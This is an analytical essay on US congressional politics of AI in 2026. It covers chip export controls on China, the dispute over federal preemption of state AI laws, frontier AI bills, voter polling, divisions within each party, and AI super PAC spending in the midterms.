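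They wrote about researchers and advocates, who can leave a coalition fairly easily. Members of Congress also have voters, donors and a party to consider, so their agreements may be even more fragile. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, by the consultancy Penta Group, describes how Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, jointly demanded in June 2026 that data centres disclose their energy use, though they had not agreed on what regulation should follow. Penta expects alliances like theirs to come under strain when the subject changes from disclosure to enforcement.

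### Why do people support the AI chip bills?

Supporters of the chip bills often say that the United States is in a race with China over AI. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained in January 2026 that members kept repeating the phrase without a strategy. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* describes how members use it to justify policies as different as less regulation, faster permits and more coal power. Andy Barr, who said the United States was close to losing the race, was one of the two Republicans who voted against the AI OVERWATCH Act. Talk of a race is therefore a poor guide to how a member will vote on chips.

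Brian Mast, the Republican sponsor of that act, mainly wants to deny China the technology. He called it "nonsensical" to give the country "any capability, any inroad, any advantage". In November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has a similar aim but focuses more on smuggling and remote access.

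Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, also wants the United States to lead in AI, but he directs much of his criticism at the Trump administration. In January he accused it of using export controls "as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China". His own bill to ban H200 sales suggests that he cares about the policy as well as criticizing Trump. An opposition party would also normally object to a decision it thought was dangerous.

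Some AI safety groups have a third reason to want chips tracked, which is that they fear developers will lose control of very advanced AI, whichever country builds it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Governments would need to know where the chips were to enforce a halt, so tracking could eventually help to limit American developers as well as Chinese ones.

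#### Where the reasons would part

A chip deal with China would divide the Republicans. If a president offered China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in return for large purchases of American soybeans and lower tariffs, Mast's and Meeks's stated reasons would lead both men to oppose it. But most Republicans on their committee voted for AI OVERWATCH while rejecting a Democratic statement that H200 sales endanger national security. Many of them may want Congress to review such sales without wanting to condemn a president of their own party for making them.

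A limit on AI development in the United States would divide the coalition differently. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to stop training models above a set level of computing power and to open their data centres to inspectors, some safety groups would be delighted. Mast and Meeks both want the United States to stay ahead, so each would have reason to object that the agreement gave up the lead that chip controls were meant to protect. Some safety advocates might accept chip sales to China as part of that agreement, which Mast would probably consider absurd.

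These are inferences from public statements, and politicians can change their minds when they have a real offer to consider. The chip measures in the December 2026 defence bill don't yet force members to choose between a permanent ban and keeping the chips for a future bargain. Those who want a permanent ban can support the 18-month ban on Blackwell sales as a first step, while those who want to bargain later can support it as a pause.

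### Is shared action enough?

One reply is that motives shouldn't matter. A chip export ban stops the same shipments whether its supporters fear the Chinese army, dislike Trump or worry about superintelligence. If members of Congress had to agree on their reasons first, they would probably pass nothing, and the chips would be sold.

The history of NATO supports this reply and suggests that a hidden disagreement doesn't have to ruin a policy. Senators who voted for the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 disagreed about whether it obliged the United States to arm its allies, yet the alliance has lasted for more than 75 years.

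The treaty and the Tonkin resolution differed in who settled the questions Congress had left open. Arming Europe required money, so Truman had to go back to Congress. When he sent more troops in 1951, the Senate debated the deployment for three months. Opponents could win concessions without ending the alliance. In Vietnam, Johnson could escalate first, and Congress then had to decide whether to pay for soldiers who were already fighting.

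The same distinction applies to the chip bills. The Blackwell ban is their soundest part, because it names the chips, the buyer and the period, much as Stix and Maas recommend. Members' different reasons for supporting it won't matter until it expires. The H200 is a harder case, because members who wanted to stop the sales and members who only wanted to be consulted could both vote for the review procedure in the House committee's version of AI OVERWATCH. But the president could veto an objection from Congress, so the procedure would usually favour the second group.

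### How can a reader test an agreement?

A vote on a narrower amendment is often the quickest way to test whether a lopsided vote hides disagreement. In 1964, a vote on Nelson's amendment would have shown whether senators wanted American troops to stay out of combat, which the 88 to 2 vote on the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution did far less to reveal. For AI chips, a good equivalent would be a recorded vote on banning H200 sales outright, as Meeks proposed. However, members sometimes write amendments mainly to embarrass the other party, so a party-line result is more convincing if the amendment would change the law. The rejected Democratic statement on the H200 had no legal force, so it is weaker evidence of a real split over policy.

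A vote that hurts a member's own constituents shows how much the member cares about the issue. Carter's grain embargo against the Soviet Union, which farmers hated, did not last long. Most voters lose little if export controls reduce Nvidia's chip sales. That could change if China retaliated by refusing to buy American soybeans, as it has in earlier trade disputes. If members from farm states still voted to keep the controls, their support would be much easier to believe.

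The pressure can also come from a member's own party. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said in November that Warren and a number of the committee's Republicans were going to "put the screws" to Nvidia. Talking Points Memo suggested this would happen even if Trump's opposition to the legislation made other Republicans lose interest, which it treated as a real possibility. A Republican's vote to override a veto would be stronger evidence of their views than a vote for the bill when it first passes.

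The test that takes longest is whether members behave the same way after the presidency changes party. Cold War trade controls did fairly well on this test. Peter Geib found that neither party's support for the president on trade control votes changed much when the White House changed hands. On AI chips, the Republicans who led the effort to restrict Trump's sales have already accepted some conflict with their own president. Democrats have had an easier time, because supporting the controls meant backing Biden, who introduced them, and opposing Trump, who was loosening them. Their position would be harder to maintain under a Democratic president who wanted to trade chips for a climate agreement or a treaty on AI, which could not happen before January 2029.

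## Is AI security becoming a party issue?

Members of Congress now divide by party over AI in general, though much less over selling AI chips to China. The broader split is recent. In 2024, House leaders appointed an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, and all 24 backed the recommendations in its 253-page report. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS that there had been "a real bipartisan push to do something".

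In June 2026 NOTUS published an attempt by one of its editors, Anusha Mathur, to record every member's views on AI. Using public statements and bills, Mathur could classify 256 members as positive towards AI, critical or mixed. Of the Republicans classified, nearly 70 per cent were positive and fewer than 15 per cent were critical. Of the Democrats, nearly 60 per cent were critical and fewer than 15 per cent were positive.

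Mathur calls the method subjective, and it covers fewer than half of the 535 members of Congress. Those who have said the most about AI may hold stronger views than the rest. Sponsoring a bill for more safeguards usually put a member in the critical camp, so the record partly measures support for regulation. It has no separate category for chip exports. A Republican who wants American companies to build AI quickly and wants to keep it from China would probably count as positive.

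About a dozen Democrats moved from critical to mixed after Mathur asked members to check their labels. Without those changes, close to 70 per cent of the Democrats would have been labelled critical.

### How does a new issue acquire party sides?

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines early state laws on AI, using a survey of state legislators and the debates over four sets of AI rules in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It looks for four "triggers" that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

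In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 per cent. The replies came from roughly 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats, so only large differences between the parties are informative. The debates in the study all led to laws between 2019 and 2022, so it can't show how often party conflict stopped a bill. They also covered subjects such as bail and job interviews, which are very different from chip exports. The four triggers are therefore more useful as a list of things to check in Congress than as a prediction.

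#### Defining the problem

State legislators mostly agreed about AI's risks in general. In the survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They began to divide over specific risks that the parties already argued about.

A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the bill would prevent racial bias, and opponents called the problem speculative. The Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept a requirement to open it to public inspection. The legislature passed this version unanimously. In Colorado, a 2021 debate about insurers' software centred on racial discrimination and ended in a party-line vote.

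Competition with China unites the parties on chip exports but helps to divide them on domestic AI regulation. The sponsors of the chip bills describe their aim as keeping advanced AI from China's armed forces, which members of both parties can support. Republicans also cite China as a reason not to regulate American developers. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, told NOTUS that AI was "a China issue", and Vince Fong, a California Republican, said more regulation now would stifle innovation.

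Blaming Trump for the danger also divides the parties, as the party-line vote on the Democratic statement about H200 sales showed. Similarly, in Myrick's experiment, a warning about China brought the parties closer when experts gave it but not when Trump did.

#### Choosing the policy tool

Among the state legislators, 67 per cent of Democrats but 38 per cent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation. Most other Republicans wanted looser oversight, and 8 per cent wanted industry to regulate itself. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties agreed to require employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans opposed a proposal to require some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, even though it included no penalties.

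Jacobson and colleagues say the first kind of agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans may accept it to prevent a stronger one.

This trigger predicts the wrong result on chips. An export ban is a very formal kind of regulation, yet most Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for one. The state Republicans were also much less willing than Democrats to expand the government's AI expertise. But in January 2026 a House Republican, Jefferson Shreve of Indiana, joined a Democrat in proposing 25 more technical experts for the bureau that runs export controls, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Republicans may find strict rules easier to accept when the main purpose is to restrain a foreign rival.

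#### Who takes part

Republican state legislators gave far more weight than Democrats to what private companies said, but that does not always turn them against regulation. The bail insurance industry helped write Idaho's law because the software threatened its business. In Colorado's 2022 debate on facial recognition, six academics supported limits and only two witnesses opposed them. Some Republicans voted for the bill, including some who had vocally opposed the insurance rules a year earlier.

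The companies also disagree about chips. Nvidia supports sales to China and Anthropic opposes them, so a Republican who listens to business can find support for either position. On domestic rules, the industry is better organized than it was in the states. Jacobson and colleagues expected AI developers to coordinate their lobbying more over time, and by 2026 some of them were funding election campaigns.

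#### Choosing the policy area

An issue can take on the party divisions of the policy area it becomes part of. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing a policy area with this in mind. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it less of a fight over policing.

Defence may not be a safe area for bipartisan agreement on AI. In the survey, 65 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. For police use of AI, the figures were 51 and 18 per cent, while the parties hardly differed on self-driving cars. Congress has agreed on some rules for military AI, mostly in the annual defence bill, but a House committee split along party lines over the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

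### The dispute over state AI laws

The longest-running fight in Congress over domestic AI rules, whether federal law should override state laws, has divided Republicans. In 2025 House Republicans proposed blocking most state and local AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Republicans split openly when the proposal came back that November, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia Republican in the House, wrote that states must keep the right to regulate AI "and anything else". Trump took the industry's side and signed an order meant to discourage state AI laws.

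The 99 to 1 vote is probably another case of people voting together for different reasons. Many Democrats wanted to keep protections states had passed, while some Republicans may have voted against a ten-year ban because it was so unpopular, without objecting to a shorter one.

The next attempt was a bipartisan draft that would override state laws for three years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, despite Trahan's involvement.

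In July Obernolte sponsored a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as one of five co-sponsors. It would require audits, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents from the developers of the most advanced models. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

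House leaders did not take up any of these ideas that summer. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in asking the leaders to act (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

#### The proposals of late 2026

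According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced AI models by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Backers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
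| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast AI capabilities grow |

Trahan said she and Obernolte were still talking, but he had not formally joined the new FRONTIER Act. The change on state laws may be one reason, since the July bill was partly meant to make rules uniform nationwide. The power to block models may be another.

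The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three bills, yet it is the only one with a Republican backer, which suggests that dislike of strict rules doesn't fully explain Republicans' positions. But Maloy is only one member, and backing a discussion draft commits a member to much less than a vote does. The Trump administration has also moved towards tougher oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to approving models, and that a White House group had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Republicans in Congress may find such rules easier to accept once a president of their own party has used them.

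### What do voters think?

Voters are much less divided than members of Congress. In the 2026 Reagan National Defense Survey, 57 per cent of Americans wanted strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and 36 per cent did not, IANS reported. Asked what should come first in chip trade policy, 64 per cent chose keeping China from gaining a military advantage in AI, and 24 per cent chose letting American companies sell abroad.

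Support for strict limits has fallen from 65 per cent in the Reagan Institute's 2025 survey. Trump's decision to allow some sales may have changed minds. But the *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) also found less support for American engagement abroad and for arming Ukraine and Taiwan, so people may have become less keen on an active foreign policy in general.

Those figures are for the whole public. The best evidence on how each party views chips is a June poll of 1,023 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours AI regulation. AIPI (2026) found majority support for the Chip Security Act in both parties, somewhat higher among Republicans. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a September poll of 1,007 likely voters that asked about AI more generally.

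| Likely voters, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the Chip Security Act | 57% | 68% | 54% |
| Put safety before innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 50% |

The question about the Chip Security Act described its checks on exports without mentioning any drawbacks, which probably raised support. The agreement on safety also weakens when a question includes a trade-off. A Politico poll in September found that 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that they were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries, and that Trump's voters cared more about staying ahead. Change Research's *Voters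 Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority in April preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China, but Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

Democrats and Republicans disagree far more about Trump's record on AI than about AI safety. They were 36 points apart on whether they approved of his record and 7 points apart on putting safety first. Democrats may have good reason to campaign on that difference. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue.

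### Does AI divide the parties internally?

Some observers think AI divides each party internally more than it divides the two parties from each other. Among Republicans, Trump and his adviser David Sacks want few limits on the industry, China hawks want to stop chip sales, and social conservatives worry about children, jobs and religion. In January two people told Axios that Republicans in Congress were privately uneasy about selling chips to China, and one of them had heard no one in the House support the sales. In the September poll, 77 per cent of Republican voters approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy, and 42 per cent had no opinion on it.

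Democrats disagree about how hard to attack the industry. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator allied with the party, proposed a halt to new AI data centres, and some Democrats think that kind of populism can win elections. Others fear losing voters who like AI, or donors in Silicon Valley. Eleven advocacy groups complained in January that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had chosen people with close ties to big technology companies to run a new AI commission. Democrats were also far more likely than Republicans to ask Mathur for a different label, which suggests they are less comfortable with their side of the argument.

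Mathur's figures allow a rough comparison of division between the parties and within them. Suppose 70 per cent of Republicans are positive and 15 per cent critical, 60 per cent of Democrats are critical and 15 per cent positive, and the rest are mixed. Two Republicans picked at random would be in opposite camps 21 per cent of the time (2 × 0.70 × 0.15), and two Democrats 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.60 × 0.15). A Republican and a Democrat would be in opposite camps 44 per cent of the time (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.15). By this measure, Congress is about twice as divided between the parties as within either one.

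The same calculation gives a very different result for voters. Asked whether safety or innovation matters more, two Republicans would choose opposite answers 26 per cent of the time, two Democrats 16 per cent, and a Republican and a Democrat 22 per cent, so voters' party is almost no help in predicting whether they will disagree.

The view that AI mainly divides parties internally therefore holds for voters' basic priorities and for the dispute over state laws, where some Republicans have joined Democrats in opposing the White House. It is wrong about the general attitudes of members of Congress. On chips, the main division has been between Congress and the president.

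### Money and the midterms

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Its main rival, Public First, supports AI regulation.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had written an AI safety bill in the New York legislature. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing figures from The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but this is poor evidence that the money worked, because he was far behind when the attacks began and Weigel thought they helped his campaign.

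The networks were more careful in the autumn. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency money together and found that the side this money supported had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Much of the money probably came from cryptocurrency companies. Democrats also did well across the country, so many of these Republicans might have lost regardless of their views on AI.

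Democrats won control of Congress and will take over its committees in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas on Nvidia, but Democratic control does not guarantee a harder line on chips. Jeffries made Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, the party's senior member on the House committee on China. One advocate told Axios that the choice could be "a big win for Nvidia".

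The change of control may make AI look more partisan even if nobody's opinions change. House Democrats can pass a strict AI bill without Republican votes, but they would normally need some Republicans to get it through the Senate and many more to override a Trump veto. A presidential election is due in 2028 and voters favour Democrats on AI, so the party may sometimes choose to hold a vote that shows how the parties differ rather than seek a weaker bill that could become law.
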